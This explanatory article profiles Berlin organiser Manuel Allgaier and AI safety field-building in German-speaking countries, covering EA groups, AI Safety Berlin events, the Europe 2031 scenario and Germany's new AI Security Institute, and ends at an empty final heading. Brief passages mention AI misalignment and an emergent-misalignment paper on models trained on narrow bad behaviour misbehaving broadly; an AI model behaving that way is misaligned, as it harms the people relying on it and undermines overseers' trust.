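# Manuel Allgaier on AI safety field-building in German-speaking countries

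## Who Manuel Allgaier is and what AI safety field-building means

Manuel Allgaier is a German community organiser who works on AI Safety Berlin, a local network for people in AI safety research, policy and field-building. He previously directed EA Berlin (2019–21) and EA Germany (2021–22), two groups in the effective altruism movement, and was the lead organiser of EAGxBerlin 2022, a conference with about 900 attendees. In his public work, he mostly sets up meetups and conferences, puts people in touch with one another, and comments online on how such communities should run.

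### AI safety and field-building

AI safety is research, policy and advocacy meant to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. For the *Berlin AI Safety Meetup April 2025* (2025), the researcher Markov prepared a talk on three routes to such harm. Bad actors can misuse AI. A system can pursue goals that do not match human values, which researchers call misalignment. People can also gradually lose influence over important institutions, even though each decision along the way looks reasonable. *AI Safety, Alignment, Machine Ethics*, by the research centre CERTAIN, lists similar causes but divides prevention among the three fields in its title, depending on the system and its use.

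Some people who work on the harms of AI object to the priorities common in this field. The Berlin non-profit AlgorithmWatch accepts in *Engaging with Long-term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) that long-term risks are serious. But it rejects a sole focus on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could match people at most mental tasks, because highly capable models already need urgent governance. The dispute matters for recruitment because the organiser of an introductory evening also chooses which dangers newcomers hear about first.

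Field-building is work that increases the number, skill and coordination of people in a field. Field-builders try to ensure that other people do the research. The usual argument for field-building is that the field has too few people. Safe AI Germany (SAIGE), a national field-building organisation that Jessica Pu Wang started in January 2026, made that argument when it announced its Berlin talk *Talent Needs in AI Safety*. SAIGE said that AI capabilities are accelerating, safety research is struggling to keep up, and too few people know enough to help.

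Many AI safety groups grew out of effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to choose how to do the most good. *Announcing plans for a German Effective Altruism Network*, a 2019 proposal by German organisers, described the aim as having as much positive impact as possible on the lives of others. That aim covers very different causes, and members in Berlin work on animal advocacy, global health, climate, AI governance and technical AI safety, according to *An EA's guide to Berlin*. Allgaier worked as a paid organiser in this general movement, and AI safety became his main public project only afterwards.

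### From first contact to a job

The fullest German description of how people enter such a field comes from Allgaier's successors at EA Germany, Sarah Tegeler and Patrick Gruban. In *EA Germany's Strategy for 2023*, Tegeler and Gruban (2023) expected most people to encounter the movement several times before they changed anything. Someone might read a news story or a book, attend a local event, and then join a fellowship (an introductory course of several weeks). Conferences and one-to-one conversations add personal connections. Finally, the person changes career, donates or volunteers. In AI safety, that would typically mean doing a research project or taking a job in a laboratory, institute or policy organisation.

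Since several contacts share the credit for one decision, Tegeler and Gruban borrowed a method from marketing, multi-touch attribution. Organisers ask people who have made a large change how much each earlier contact contributed. The value of a programme is then roughly a product:

people reached × share who go on to act × weight of the programme in their decision × counterfactual impact per person

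Counterfactual impact is the difference between what a programme's participants do and what they would have done without it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80 people hear a talk on AI risk, four of them later take jobs in AI safety, and those four credit the talk with a tenth of their decision. The talk then accounts for 0.4 of a career change, or less if some of the four would have found the field anyway.

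Tegeler and Gruban called their model a first, very rough sketch, and its inputs are hard to get. People misjudge what led them to act. A donor's future gifts are fairly easy to estimate, but a career change can take years and its value is very uncertain. Interviews with members also miss people who took significant action on their own.

Between February and May 2020, Ilin, Oelfke and Jehn surveyed the coordinators of all 25 German EA groups they knew of. They found that events on AI could draw about 80 people with a little advertising, for example to computer science students. General introductions to EA and talks on animal suffering drew far fewer. But the coordinators also thought that individual attention often recruited people better than events did, and they counted one-to-one career coaching among their big successes. These are organisers' impressions, and nobody tracked what the people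 who attended the AI events did afterwards.

Henning Peters is one example of someone who followed this path. He took a career planning course that EA Germany ran after Allgaier's time there, then applied to a charity incubator he had not previously known about and co-founded an organisation called ACTRA. His account is a testimonial in the course's own announcement, so it shows how the path can work but not how often it does. The course also gave general EA career advice and was not an AI safety programme.

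### EA Berlin and EA Germany, 2019–22

Allgaier studied environmental science, economics and IT, and worked in sustainability consulting and charity management before he became a paid organiser. From 2019, the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), an international organisation that supports EA groups, funded him to run EA Berlin full-time. At the time of their survey, Ilin and colleagues knew of no other paid community builder in Germany. Most of the 25 groups had five to ten active members. Six doubted that they would last much longer, mainly because their most active members had left, often for a job.

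Most German groups centred on universities, but EA Berlin had professionals as well as students. In a 2023 comment, Allgaier called it the seventh-largest city group in the movement, with hundreds of engaged members.

In 2021 Allgaier moved to the national post of director of EA Germany, which for most of his tenure was probably one grant-funded organiser working alongside volunteers. The registered association, founded in 2019 under another name, had its own volunteer board. Tegeler and Gruban write that one person, whom they do not name, worked independently of the association on a national CEA grant from 2020 to 2022. The description fits Allgaier, although he dates his national role from 2021. A separate charity, Effektiv Spenden, ran the German EA website. The association hired a part-time operations associate in late 2021 and took the name EA Germany only in 2022, the year Tegeler and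 Gruban took over as co-directors.

Allgaier later put the community he served at about 500 active members. Ilin and colleagues had counted roughly 150 active members in local groups in 2020, and about 300 members in total. The two figures for active members can't be compared to measure growth, because Allgaier gives neither an exact date nor a definition of "active", and the survey's count left out people with no local group. Ilin and colleagues guessed that there were between 10 and 100 motivated people without one.

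Other people wrote the two documents that best describe German EA priorities around the time of his directorship, and neither puts AI safety first. In the 2020 survey, groups mentioned animal suffering and rationality most often, but only eight of the 25 groups mentioned each. Ilin and colleagues saw no dominant topic, though they warned that the interviews may have captured whatever was easiest to give a talk about. Tegeler and Gruban, writing just after the handover, listed ten foundational programmes for 2023, none specific to AI safety. One of the organisation's stated values was to represent causes fairly.

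Career advice has its own programme on that list. EA Germany planned to offer one-to-one conversations to people whom 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, had already advised or turned away, and to promising people who applied through EA Germany's website. It would judge the programme by how many people it advised and what next steps they took. Stakeholders had asked for career advice specific to Germany and for events on particular causes. These plans are some evidence of what the organisation was like when Allgaier left. It is harder to tell how far they continued his priorities, because the new directors based them on new interviews and on strategies from other countries.

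### EAGxBerlin 2022

An EAGx is a regional effective altruism conference run by local organisers with CEA's support. These conferences are meant to introduce people to the basics of EA and to the wider community, as *Attend an EAGx or EA group event* explains. Allgaier led the one in Berlin in September 2022. He reported that about 900 people attended, roughly as many as came to the movement's main London conference before the pandemic, and that they rated it 8.7 out of 10 on average. He added that some smaller EAGx conferences had reportedly scored above 9.

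Both figures are his own. They measure participation and satisfaction, not whether anyone changed career afterwards. Tegeler and Gruban report that more than 400 of the visitors were German. If both counts are right, up to about half of the audience came from other countries, so the attendance figure doesn't measure the size of the German community.

Allgaier read all the feedback from participants. Some newcomers to investing found a session on the subject helpful, but other participants, including people with more expertise, criticised it. He has argued that for most people an EAGx is worth about as much as one of the main conferences, which are harder to get into. He presented this view as drawn from experience, to console people whom the main conference had rejected, though as an organiser of an EAGx he has an interest in it.

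Allgaier's approach to admissions was fairly open. In a later comment, he wrote that he had let in people he disliked or felt unsure about. He felt it would have been wrong to turn them away unless other organisers had reviewed the decision and, where possible, the applicant had given their side. He thought personal preference was a good enough basis for choosing guests at a private party, but not at a major community event.

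### The move to AI safety

Allgaier stopped doing paid work for the EA movement in 2022 but continued to advise EA Berlin without pay. His forum profile from the following period describes a career break to explore "some longtermist & AI Safety ideas" alongside private projects. Longtermism is the view that improving the distant future is a key moral priority.

During that break, around 2024, Allgaier made a few small donations on Manifund, a crowdfunding site for charitable projects. He gave $100 towards office space for AI safety researchers in Serbia, $200 to a career programme for experienced professionals, and $22 to Apart, which supports AI safety research. He liked that Apart's projects contributed to research and helped young researchers advance their careers. He explained that he gave the $22 partly because he had promised the donation when he bought someone's event ticket and wanted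 to try out the site.

By early 2025 he was hosting AI safety meetups. One invitation, for AI Safety Berlin's *AI Safety Meetup*, is signed "Guy & Manuel". His current profile lists work on aisafety.berlin, the network's website and public name, and on an unspecified "matching tool". He had gone from a movement with many causes to working on a single one. EA Germany (2025) also planned to narrow its work, but by shifting emphasis from broad community-building towards a smaller, highly committed network.

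He has continued to do some general EA organising. In March 2026, for example, he posted an invitation to a community hike in the Grunewald, a forest in western Berlin.

### The written record

Allgaier's public record consists mostly of short posts, comments and event pages. A listing of 20 posts under his name on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, runs from June 2022 to April 2026. Sixteen are event notices. Co-hosts posted six of the 20, including notices for a talk on Berlin politics and a role-play of AI risk scenarios. The other four are a link to *AI 2027*, a scenario by other writers; a thread for thanking people; a page for his brief remarks; and a proposal for neighbourhood meetups, which is the only one that develops an argument of his own.

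Allgaier gives his opinions mainly in his comments, and one version of his profile shows 106 of them. They are often a few sentences long and openly tentative, sometimes with a one-line summary at the top and a disclaimer at the bottom. They also cover topics well beyond AI. He has suggested ways to protect democracy in Germany, including investigative journalism and less bureaucracy, and has followed a congressional primary in New York in which AI regulation was an issue. On LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI, he remarked that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, does not seem to hold one consistent set of beliefs.

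The brevity may be partly a matter of taste. In 2026 he criticised int/a, a volunteer-run group whose members he liked, for moving slowly. He wanted the group to hold more meetups and publish forum posts sooner, even if they were less polished.

Records like these are good evidence of what Allgaier organised, when, and with whom, but weaker evidence of what he believes, especially where several hosts share a text. He posted the invitation to the June 2025 *AI Futures Forum (BlueDot Impact & aisafety.berlin collab)*, but the hosts write in it that "we have teamed up with AI Safety Berlin", so "we" must be BlueDot Impact, an organisation that trains people for AI safety work. Allgaier presumably agreed with the invitation's case for strong AI communities in countries like Germany, but he probably didn't write it.

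Most of the record concerns Berlin. Eight of the 20 titles name the city, a ninth is for the Grunewald hike, and two are for a retreat for East Germany. His year or so as national director and AI Safety Berlin's *Online Q&A* session on EU research funding had a wider scope. None of the titles mentions Austria or Switzerland, and both countries have their own organisers. Steimke, a community manager at EA Switzerland, reports more than seven years of field-building in EA and AI safety, and the forum profile of Moispointner, who works for Effektiv Spenden, lists a 2025 EA Vienna Christmas party.

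## How AI Safety Berlin brings newcomers into the field

AI Safety Berlin launched publicly in February 2025. The organisers had no funding and were running the network in a personal capacity when gergo (2025) shared their launch message with other field-builders in *AIS Berlin, events, opportunities and the flipped gameboard*. The EA Forum's *People directory* lists Allgaier as a co-founder, and other hosts named in invitations include Guy, Alex and Trevor. They mostly offer single events, so a newcomer can try one evening or one lunch without committing to a programme.

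### Reading and open meetups

The organisers point newcomers to an introductory page on the network's website, where articles and videos give a rough overview of catastrophic risks from AI and what people can do about them. They call the reading helpful but not required, and say that people needn't finish it all. For an early 2025 meetup, AI Safety Berlin also suggested a forum post on recent developments, such as the Chinese model DeepSeek and the $500 billion Stargate data-centre project.

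The open meetups are for people who work on AI safety or are interested in it. At that early 2025 meetup, doors opened at 19:15 and the talk and questions ran from 19:45 to 20:30. The next ten minutes were open for anyone to make an announcement or pitch a topic. People then split into small groups, usually until 22:30 or later. The hosts said people could skip the talk and arrive for the pitches. The pitches are probably the most useful part of the evening for someone who knows nobody, because they show who is working on what and give that person a reason to approach a stranger.

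Some talks are introductory, like Markov's in April 2025 on the ways AI could cause harm, while others are specialised. At AI Safety Berlin's *Berlin AI Safety Meetup July 2025* (2025), Guy described his work for the SL5 Task Force, which develops plans and prototypes for protecting future AI models from the most capable attackers. The think tank RAND calls this level of protection Security Level 5. The team assumes there is no time to wait until AI companies have a financial reason to build such defences. The invitation, AI Safety Berlin's *SL5 Task Force*, still recommended the evening as a good starting point for newcomers. That description fits the conversations afterwards better than the talk, since the hosts expected several people from technical safety and governance to attend.

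### Papers and courses

In March 2025 AI Safety Berlin held a meetup on current projects and recent papers, in particular one on emergent misalignment. Emergent misalignment is the finding that training a language model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it behave badly in unrelated situations. Newcomers can hear there how people in the field judge a new result and ask about it.

That was a single meetup, however, and AI Safety Berlin doesn't seem to run a regular reading group or a structured course. A separate Berlin group, BLISS, does run a reading group, where someone who enjoyed the March meetup could have continued. Craig Dickson led a series there on technical alignment, beginning with a 2022 paper in which OpenAI had people compare a model's answers and then trained the model towards the answers they preferred (BLISS Berlin, *BLISS Reading Group*). Another season opened with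 three alignment papers, the first of which studied what happens inside a model when emergent misalignment appears (BLISS Berlin, *Bliss Reading Group*).

A local group can rely on central organisers for courses. ENAIS, a European network for AI safety groups, handles the applications and infrastructure for its AI Safety Collab course, so local organisers mainly recruit. ENAIS's *AI Safety Collab 2026 Winter* estimated their workload at two to ten hours a week before the course and at most three hours a week during it. This arrangement would suit an unpaid team like Berlin's, though it is unclear whether Berlin took part. Allgaier took an outside course, AI Safety Fundamentals, to learn about AI governance.

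### Coworking days with a shared lunch

Coworking days bring newcomers together with people working in the field. AI Safety Berlin's *AI Safety Lunch + Coworking @ Machwerk* was open to newcomers as well as researchers, policy makers, advocates and field-builders. The network paid for desks from 10:00 to 17:00, and participants bought their own lunch for about €10 at a nearby canteen. They could come for the desks, the lunch or both. Participants could look for collaborators, ask for feedback on their work and career plans, or just listen. Allgaier and his co-hosts offered to meet newcomers, answer their questions and introduce them to others.

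The organisers have run their lunch and coworking events differently at different venues. For AI Safety Berlin's *AI Safety Lunch + Coworking @ Techspace*, they offered to buy a day pass for anyone who wanted one, and asked people who could afford it to pay the €29.75 themselves. At the Cambridge Innovation Center (CIC), the network rented desks next to the Berlin site of the Foresight Institute, which works on AI for science and safety. *AI Safety Lunch + Coworking @ CIC* added an optional round of introductions and pitches before lunch, and a talk or workshop afterwards. In one of these slots, Ben Balde presented ControlAI's campaign to prevent human extinction from AI. The campaign had the support of more than 100 UK lawmakers and was expanding to Germany.

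With these additions, the coworking day came to resemble the evening meetup, except that people could also work near one another for several hours. A newcomer who is unsure what an AI safety job involves can talk over lunch with someone who has one and ask follow-up questions in the afternoon.

### Chat groups and advice

Between events, the network sends announcements on Telegram, Signal and WhatsApp, and members talk in a Telegram community chat. Someone who has been to one meetup can hear about the next and ask questions in the meantime. People can also write to the organisers directly or send anonymous feedback.

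Career advice at AI Safety Berlin seems to be informal. Participants can ask for it at the lunches, and the invitation to the AI Futures Forum linked to contacts for personal advice. Allgaier describes himself as a coach in his EA Forum entry. But the group does not appear to have an advising programme with applications and follow-up, such as the one-to-one career conversations that EA Germany planned for 2023.

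Other organisations in Germany hold career events. SAIGE hosted a 90-minute online talk, *Some useful intuitions if you care about your AI Safety career*, for which 124 people signed up. The speaker, Tzu Kit Chan, chief of staff at Atlas Computing, discussed the skills and judgement such a career needs. The Hertie AI Policy Initiative, a student-led group at the Hertie School in Berlin, held a smaller talk, *AI Safety Careers & Policy Fellowships*, with Archana Vaidheeswaran, a former programme manager at Apart. These talks reach more people at once than a conversation over lunch, but lunch gives newcomers a chance to get a response to their own plans.

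The network has also organised an event for people past the introductory stage. In *AI Governance Berlin*, Allgaier and Hecker counted at least ten AI governance professionals in the city and more than 30 other people with relevant policy expertise. They suspected many of them did not know about one another, so they planned an invitation-only evening for 12 to 20 guests, each with relevant expertise and at least 50 hours of study or work in AI governance. When introducing themselves, guests could ask for career or strategy advice, or for feedback on an idea. According to the event page, eleven people attended. The 50-hour threshold excluded complete beginners, but someone who had finished an introductory course and already worked in policy could have met it.

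Allgaier is also working on a "matching tool", apparently the match-making service described in his EA Forum entry as early-stage and not yet public. There is no public description of whom it would match or how.

### A newcomer's day at the AI Futures Forum

In June 2025, AI Safety Berlin ran the AI Futures Forum with BlueDot Impact, combining most of these formats in one day. The hosts invited everyone from alignment researchers to people "just dipping [their] toes into AI", and especially encouraged women and other underrepresented groups to come.

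Suppose a software developer has read about AI risk but knows nobody in the field. She registers, and the hosts must approve her registration, according to an early version of BlueDot Impact's *AI Futures Forum*. She can suggest a discussion topic on the form. If she has little time to prepare, the hosts recommend a ten-minute video or an article by 80,000 Hours.

The newcomer arrives at 11:00 for coffee. At 11:15 Allgaier and Al-Hussein, from BlueDot Impact, welcome everyone and explain the goals of the day. At 11:30 there is half an hour of flash talks on AI forecasting, safety and governance. The hosts first planned to give each speaker two to five minutes, but the final programme in BlueDot Impact's *AI Futures Forum* allowed one to three. The talks are too short to teach her much about any subject, but they let her see perhaps ten or more people and choose whom to talk to.

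At noon she joins a small group for an hour, choosing between technical safety (including alignment and evals, which are tests of what a model can do and how it behaves), policy and governance, and building the AI safety ecosystem. Everyone has lunch at 13:00, and people who only want the informal part can arrive then.

The open space begins at 14:00. Participants propose their own discussions, give more flash talks or ask the speakers questions. The hosts also help arrange one-to-one conversations between people with shared interests. If the developer wants to work on evals, they might introduce her to someone who already does, and she could ask which skills she lacks and what to try first. The hosts did not publish how they chose the pairs. The day ends with a wrap-up at 17:45 to plan next steps, and an optional dinner or picnic.

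The open space had three and three-quarter hours in the programme, compared with an hour and a half for the flash talks and small groups combined. A confident newcomer would have a lot of time with the people she most wants to meet, but a shy one could get much less out of the afternoon, so the help with matching matters more for her. The programme is only a plan, so we can't tell from it how many such conversations took place or whether anything came of them.

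### What the attendance figures can and cannot tell

The event pages show that the lunches were smaller than the other events. Three AI Safety Berlin lunches at Machwerk had 22, 12 and 9 people, and the lunch at Techspace had 15. The early 2025 meetup with Markov had 43, and the AI Futures Forum had 76. A later evening on the Europe 2031 scenario, aimed at professionals and people prepared to take action, had 206.

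Even as head counts, these figures are approximate. The event pages show how many people are "going" beforehand and how many "went" afterwards, but the organisers don't say whether anyone checked attendance, so the second number may just be the final count of registrations. Counts from before an event are even harder to compare because they keep changing. The Forum had 62 people "going" at one point and 76 who "went" in the end. For the same reason, the count of 32 people going to AI Safety Berlin's *AI Safety Lunch, Coworking & Talk with Ben from ControlAI* doesn't prove that a speaker makes a lunch more popular, although that seems likely.

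The figures can't be added up to give the size of the network, because someone who went to all the lunches, the meetup and the Forum is counted each time. The figures also don't separate newcomers from researchers who came to see their friends.

The figures are even less useful for judging counterfactual impact, because they count each person equally however much the event affected them. People who give up a Saturday or an evening to discuss AI risk are already interested, and some would have found an online course or another group within a few months. The event may have brought a career change forward a little for them or made no difference, while one conversation could have been decisive for someone else.

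Small events may therefore be worth more than their size suggests. The Forum's count was about six times that of the 12-person lunch. In Tegeler and Gruban's rough model, the two events would have the same value if the product of the other factors were about six times as high for the lunch. That is possible if lunch guests get detailed advice on their plans, but there is no public data to test it. The organisers could learn more by asking newcomers at registration what they plan to do, and asking a year later what they did and why.

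### Neighbourhood groups

In March 2025 Allgaier proposed a much smaller kind of meeting, which he called "actually local groups". He was writing for effective altruists in general, not specifically for AI safety newcomers. He argued that members in cities like London and Berlin often travel 30 to 45 minutes or more to see others from their local group. Few people will make that journey for a lunch or an afternoon walk, so the short meetings that would fit most easily into a week don't happen.

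His solution was to use the EA Forum's existing member map. Most Berlin members had entered only "Berlin", so the map placed them all in the city centre. He asked them to give a postcode or nearby landmark instead, accurate to about 300 metres, and advised against a full address because profiles are public. They could also add a photo and a sentence or two about their interests to make it easier for neighbours to write to them.

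Someone then has to invite people. Allgaier suggested either choosing a time and place and inviting at least five people, or agreeing a date with one person and then inviting everyone else. He wrote that the worst likely outcome is that people decline or don't reply, and that in his experience they like to be asked. He offered to help organise lunches if enough people were interested. He also hoped members might use the map when they moved house, so that clusters of shared flats could form, with their own chat groups.

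The post received 100 points, the most of any in his list, but points don't measure whether any readers met for lunch. One commenter pointed out that some members have no neighbourhood group to join. The commenter would have needed a bus, two flights and a train to meet other members in person, and recommended EA Anywhere, an online community. The commenter thought it was not as good as living within walking distance of friends, but said it brought together people from many countries.

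That objection applies to much of Germany as well. Most of the German groups in the 2020 survey were too small to survive being divided by neighbourhood. The plan also depends on people who already have a forum profile, so it is better at keeping members in touch than at finding new ones.

In a later comment, Allgaier agreed that people should "be the change they want to see" more often, especially in field-building. To limit reputational risk, he said, anyone who uses the EA name for public outreach should at least tell CEA or a paid local organiser first. If the project might harm others, they could leave out the name or try it on a small scale with people who will give honest feedback. A neighbourhood lunch is appealing as a first event partly because it carries little of that risk.

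### Stories and role-play

Allgaier also argued in spring 2025 that newcomers need more than arguments, in a comment on the Manifund funding page for *Out of This Box*, a comedy musical about AI safety. In the show, a start-up creates the first artificial superintelligence, Jean-Luc. Its writers, Stephan Wäldchen and Lara Weber, put ideas such as misalignment and superhuman persuasion into the plot instead of explaining them in the abstract.

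Allgaier wrote that the field needs more stories to engage people emotionally, because for most people rational arguments "alone won't do". He thought there were hardly any such stories yet, especially as musicals or videos, and hoped that Netflix might one day turn this show into a series. He also suggested that donors cover the financial risk and get their money back if ticket sales were good enough. He had seen only parts of the show when he wrote this. He was probably also supporting a colleague, since the producer was an AI researcher called Guy and the team included the organiser of Berlin's AI safety community.

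He had already tried a more playful approach, a role-playing game he learned on the AI Safety Fundamentals course in 2023. He developed it further, ran it twice at that year's EAGxBerlin with about 35 players each time, and then offered it again to EA Berlin. *AI Risk Scenario Roleplay* sets the game in 2030, when OpenAI has announced a model that would be better than humans at almost every task and cost $10 an hour. Most experts see no evidence that it is clearly misaligned, but they can't guarantee that it is safe. OpenAI plans to start training in two weeks and release the model in six, so the White House calls a five-day summit.

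Players form groups of about five and play the US president, the head of an AI company, a technical safety expert, a spokesperson for a G7 working group on AI regulation, and the head of the US National Security Agency. They have ten minutes to choose a role, read a briefing and prepare, then half an hour to negotiate. Allgaier left out China, campaign groups and rival companies to keep the groups small. He described the game as a "more creative and intuitive approach" that complements academic ones, but still recommended an introductory text to complete beginners. Having to defend the company's timetable, or delay it without proof of danger, gives players direct experience of deciding under uncertainty, which a lecture can't.

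In April 2025 Allgaier shared *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of how superhuman AI might arrive, and called it the best-researched report he knew on a plausible AGI risk scenario. He suggested passing it on to newcomers and sceptics, and asked for good critiques. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote it, later said on the AXRP podcast (*Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, 2026) that it was written as a story partly because a scenario feels more pressing or real than an abstract argument, and people are more likely to read it to the end.

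That strength is also a risk, because a vivid story can make one possible future seem likelier than the evidence justifies, and newcomers are the least able to notice this. Allgaier's request for critiques and the discussion he planned after the role-play are sensible precautions.

It is less clear whether stories reach people outside the field. About 300 people from EAGxBerlin saw a shortened version of the musical in 2024, along with 70 people who had no connection to EA. The producers report that, in an informal poll, many viewers said it encouraged them to think about and discuss AI safety. Ryan Kidd, who gave $6,400 to the project, found it hilarious but worried that it might interest only a niche EA audience. Kidd estimated that the same money would have paid an AI safety researcher for about three weeks. Kidd also encouraged the producers to show the musical to people outside EA, survey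 them and change it if necessary.

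## Links to German and EU AI policy

AI Safety Berlin's events also put people in touch with AI policy. In their invitation to the AI Futures Forum, AI Safety Berlin and BlueDot Impact gave a reason for building this kind of community in Germany. Their argument has four steps:

1. AI will transform the economy and society within two to five years.
2. This could go very well or very badly, depending on what people do now.
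3. Strong communities with international connections are key to handling the change.
4. "AI middle power" countries like Germany therefore need such communities too, as well as hubs such as San Francisco, Washington, London and Brussels.

An AI middle power is a country that does not lead the development of the most capable AI models but has enough economic or political weight to influence it.

Two to five years from June 2025 is mid-2027 to mid-2030. A date that close makes the work urgent but makes some kinds of field-building less useful. A student who discovered the field at the Forum might need several years to reach a job with any influence over policy. If the hosts are right about the timing, introducing people who already have such jobs to one another may be more useful. Allgaier and Hecker tried to do this with their evening for AI governance professionals.

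The case for working in Germany is also open to question. Companies in the US and China build most of the leading models, so an organiser with little time and money might achieve more in San Francisco or Brussels. But *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute* (Pralle, Frei and colleagues, 2026) points out that national security remains the responsibility of each EU member state. German officials therefore have to make some decisions about AI themselves and need people who can advise them.

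The biggest gap in the argument is how a strong community leads to better policy. People can meet every month and learn a lot without affecting any decisions. To change policy, someone has to take a government job, advise an official, send a ministry a proposal or persuade a member of parliament, and the government has to act differently as a result. Meetups can help people find the knowledge and contacts for this, but they have to do the rest of the work outside the meetups.

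### The Europe 2031 evening

The clearest example of contact with policy professionals is *Getting European AI Right*, an evening event that AI Safety Berlin held in 2026 with the student-led Hertie AI Policy Initiative. It took place after the Europe 2031 scenario came out on 11 June, probably that summer. Allgaier signed the invitation for AI Safety Berlin, and Shikhar signed for the Hertie group.

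The guests were two of the scenario's co-authors, Maximilian Negele and Philip Fox, who leads European AI policy work at KIRA, a German centre for research on AI risks. The hosts asked everyone to read at least the ten-minute summary beforehand. They planned 45 minutes of questions to the authors, then 105 minutes of discussion at tables hosted by the authors and by people working in AI safety and policy. With 206 people listed as attending, few could question a speaker directly, so the tables probably offered a better chance to talk to someone with policy experience.

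Europe 2031 (2026) is a story about Europe losing the ability to shape its own future because it responds too weakly to AI. Fox, Negele and their co-authors argue that Europe misjudged how fast AI would advance, how much it would change and how easily Europe could catch up. They put Europe's share of the world's AI computing power at 5%, compared with 80% for the US. Europe therefore has little to bargain with for access to the best models.

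In the story, the US starts rationing frontier AI by country in 2029. Most of Europe lands in the second tier, and US cloud companies halve the computing power they allocate to it. A year later, the leading US AI company is buying up struggling European carmakers and turning their plants into robot factories. In 2031 the White House demands control of Europe's last source of leverage, ASML, the Dutch company whose chip-making machines the whole AI race depends on.

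Europe 2031 concludes that Europe should make itself indispensable instead of trying half-heartedly to be self-sufficient. It calls for huge investment in computing power, partly with American companies, as well as labour-market reform and more support for robotics. It also calls for the Netherlands, Germany and France to form a small coalition with countries such as Norway, the UK, Canada, Japan and South Korea. Each has something the AI supply chain needs, and together they could demand access to frontier models or insist on safer ones. The Forum's hosts had left this mechanism out of their middle-power argument. Europe 2031 also gives field-building a role, listing community builders among the people it needs to have any effect.

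*Europe 2031* says that it is not a prediction and that it almost certainly gets things wrong. It also acknowledges that it concentrates on European sovereignty and only touches on other problems, some arguably more pressing. Science|Business' *Europe 2031 scenario offers stark message about consequences of European inaction* gives its length as 18,000 words. The scenario got a lot of attention, and ARY News' *Europe’s viral doomsday scenario explained* (2026) reported controversy among EU policymakers. It also noted that the scenario appeared one day before the Trump administration decided to block Anthropic's model Fable, which made the warnings about access look timely.

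*AI Preparedness*, a report by the think tank CFG, raises a more substantial objection, though it was not written as a reply to the scenario. It describes AI's path as radically uncertain and sets out five possible futures, from a plateau to AI systems that automate their own improvement. Policymakers who bet heavily on one future may be unprepared for the others. This objection is stronger against some of the Europe 2031 proposals than others. Tens of gigawatts of new data-centre capacity would be an expensive mistake if progress stalled, whereas a coalition of middle powers would cost much less and could be useful in several of the five futures.

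None of this shows whether Allgaier agrees with the Europe 2031 scenario. He and his co-host invited people to challenge its assumptions and discuss alternatives. He had praised *AI 2027*, which inspired Europe 2031, but *AI 2027* does not argue for the European programme.

### Campaigns and elections

Ben Balde's lunch talk about ControlAI introduced the network to a different kind of policy work. Fox and Negele came to discuss an analysis and its recommendations, while ControlAI asks lawmakers to back a campaign against extinction risks from AI. AI Safety Berlin announced that the campaign was expanding to Germany, the US and Canada. There is no public record of whether anyone at the lunch offered to help with the German campaign, or of any German lawmaker joining because of the talk. More than 100 lawmakers support the campaign in the UK, but their support doesn't show that it has changed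 any law.

The two events also had different priorities. Europe 2031 is mainly about power and prosperity, though it takes the risk of extinction seriously, while ControlAI's campaign puts that risk first. By hosting both, the network gives its members a choice of approaches, which is another reason not to treat its list of speakers as Allgaier's political programme.

His own comments on politics are brief. In 2026 he looked briefly at the campaign of Alex Bores, a Democratic candidate for Congress in New York who favoured AI regulation, and thought it sounded promising. He told a voter in the district about it, and she did her own research, decided to vote for Bores and campaigned a little among friends and colleagues.

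Bores lost the June primary by 35% to 39%. Allgaier wrote that a political group opposed to AI regulation had spent $8 million against Bores, which apparently prompted other groups to spend $19 million in support. He calculated that the combined spending came to roughly $270 per vote, with about 100,000 votes cast. He asked whether the result changed anyone's view of donating to candidates like Bores, but did not give his own answer.

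The $270 combines both sides' spending, so it measures how expensive the race was rather than what it costs to win a vote. The result can't answer his question either, because nobody knows how Bores would have done without the money. In a separate comment about protecting democracy in Germany, rather than about AI policy, Allgaier suggested that people with the right skills might work on campaigns for parties such as the Greens, Volt, Die Linke or the SPD.

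### The German AI Security Institute

On 8 June 2026, three days before Europe 2031 came out, Germany's National Security Council decided to create a German AI Security Institute (DE-AISI). Pralle and colleagues report that the government wants the institute to provide scientific and technical expertise on frontier models and to support strategic risk assessment. For example, it could test whether a new model makes it easier to attack a power grid and advise ministries on how to prepare. More than two years earlier, in Seoul, Germany had endorsed an international statement in favour of such institutes.

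DE-AISI will not regulate companies. The EU's AI Office supervises general-purpose models under the AI Act, and German authorities enforce other parts of the law. The institute's separation from enforcement matters because it will depend on AI companies for early access to their models. But for now DE-AISI consists of a "nucleus" at two authorities with enforcement powers. The Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) covers security, and the Federal Network Agency covers safety. Pralle and colleagues worry that companies will withhold information if the Network Agency could use it to request action against them. They suggest that the institute share only general findings with the two authorities.

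In *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries*, Wählisch (2026) is more worried that DE-AISI will find a serious danger and nobody will act on it. Wählisch wants the government to decide in advance which authority can demand a correction and when to inform the public. The two concerns are hard to address together, because companies have more reason to refuse access if findings lead directly to enforcement, but the tests may change nothing if nobody acts on the findings.

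The institute's scope is also undecided. The Council's decision seems to have been mainly about cybersecurity, although the digital ministry has promised a broader second phase that includes the opportunities of AI. Several proposals would add chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, as well as loss of human control over AI. According to Wählisch, researchers at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence want a much wider remit that covers privacy and the use of AI in employment. The scope will affect who can work there, because an institute limited to cyberattacks would have little use for someone who studies whether models pursue goals of their own.

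By early autumn the government had confirmed that DE-AISI would not be a regulator. On 31 August it chose Berlin for the institute's first phase. The digital and interior ministries set up the institute jointly, according to invest-in.berlin's *Berlin Gets Germany's New AI Safety Institute* (2026). The location of the second phase and the institute's permanent legal form were still undecided, and the state of Saarland hoped to host the second phase. As of 27 October, the government still had no concrete long-term plans for the institute's organisation, staff or funding, and intended to expand it step by step, according to the Deutscher Bundestag news item *Schrittweiser Ausbau des KI-Sicherheitsinstituts AISI* (2026).

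### Who pressed for the institute

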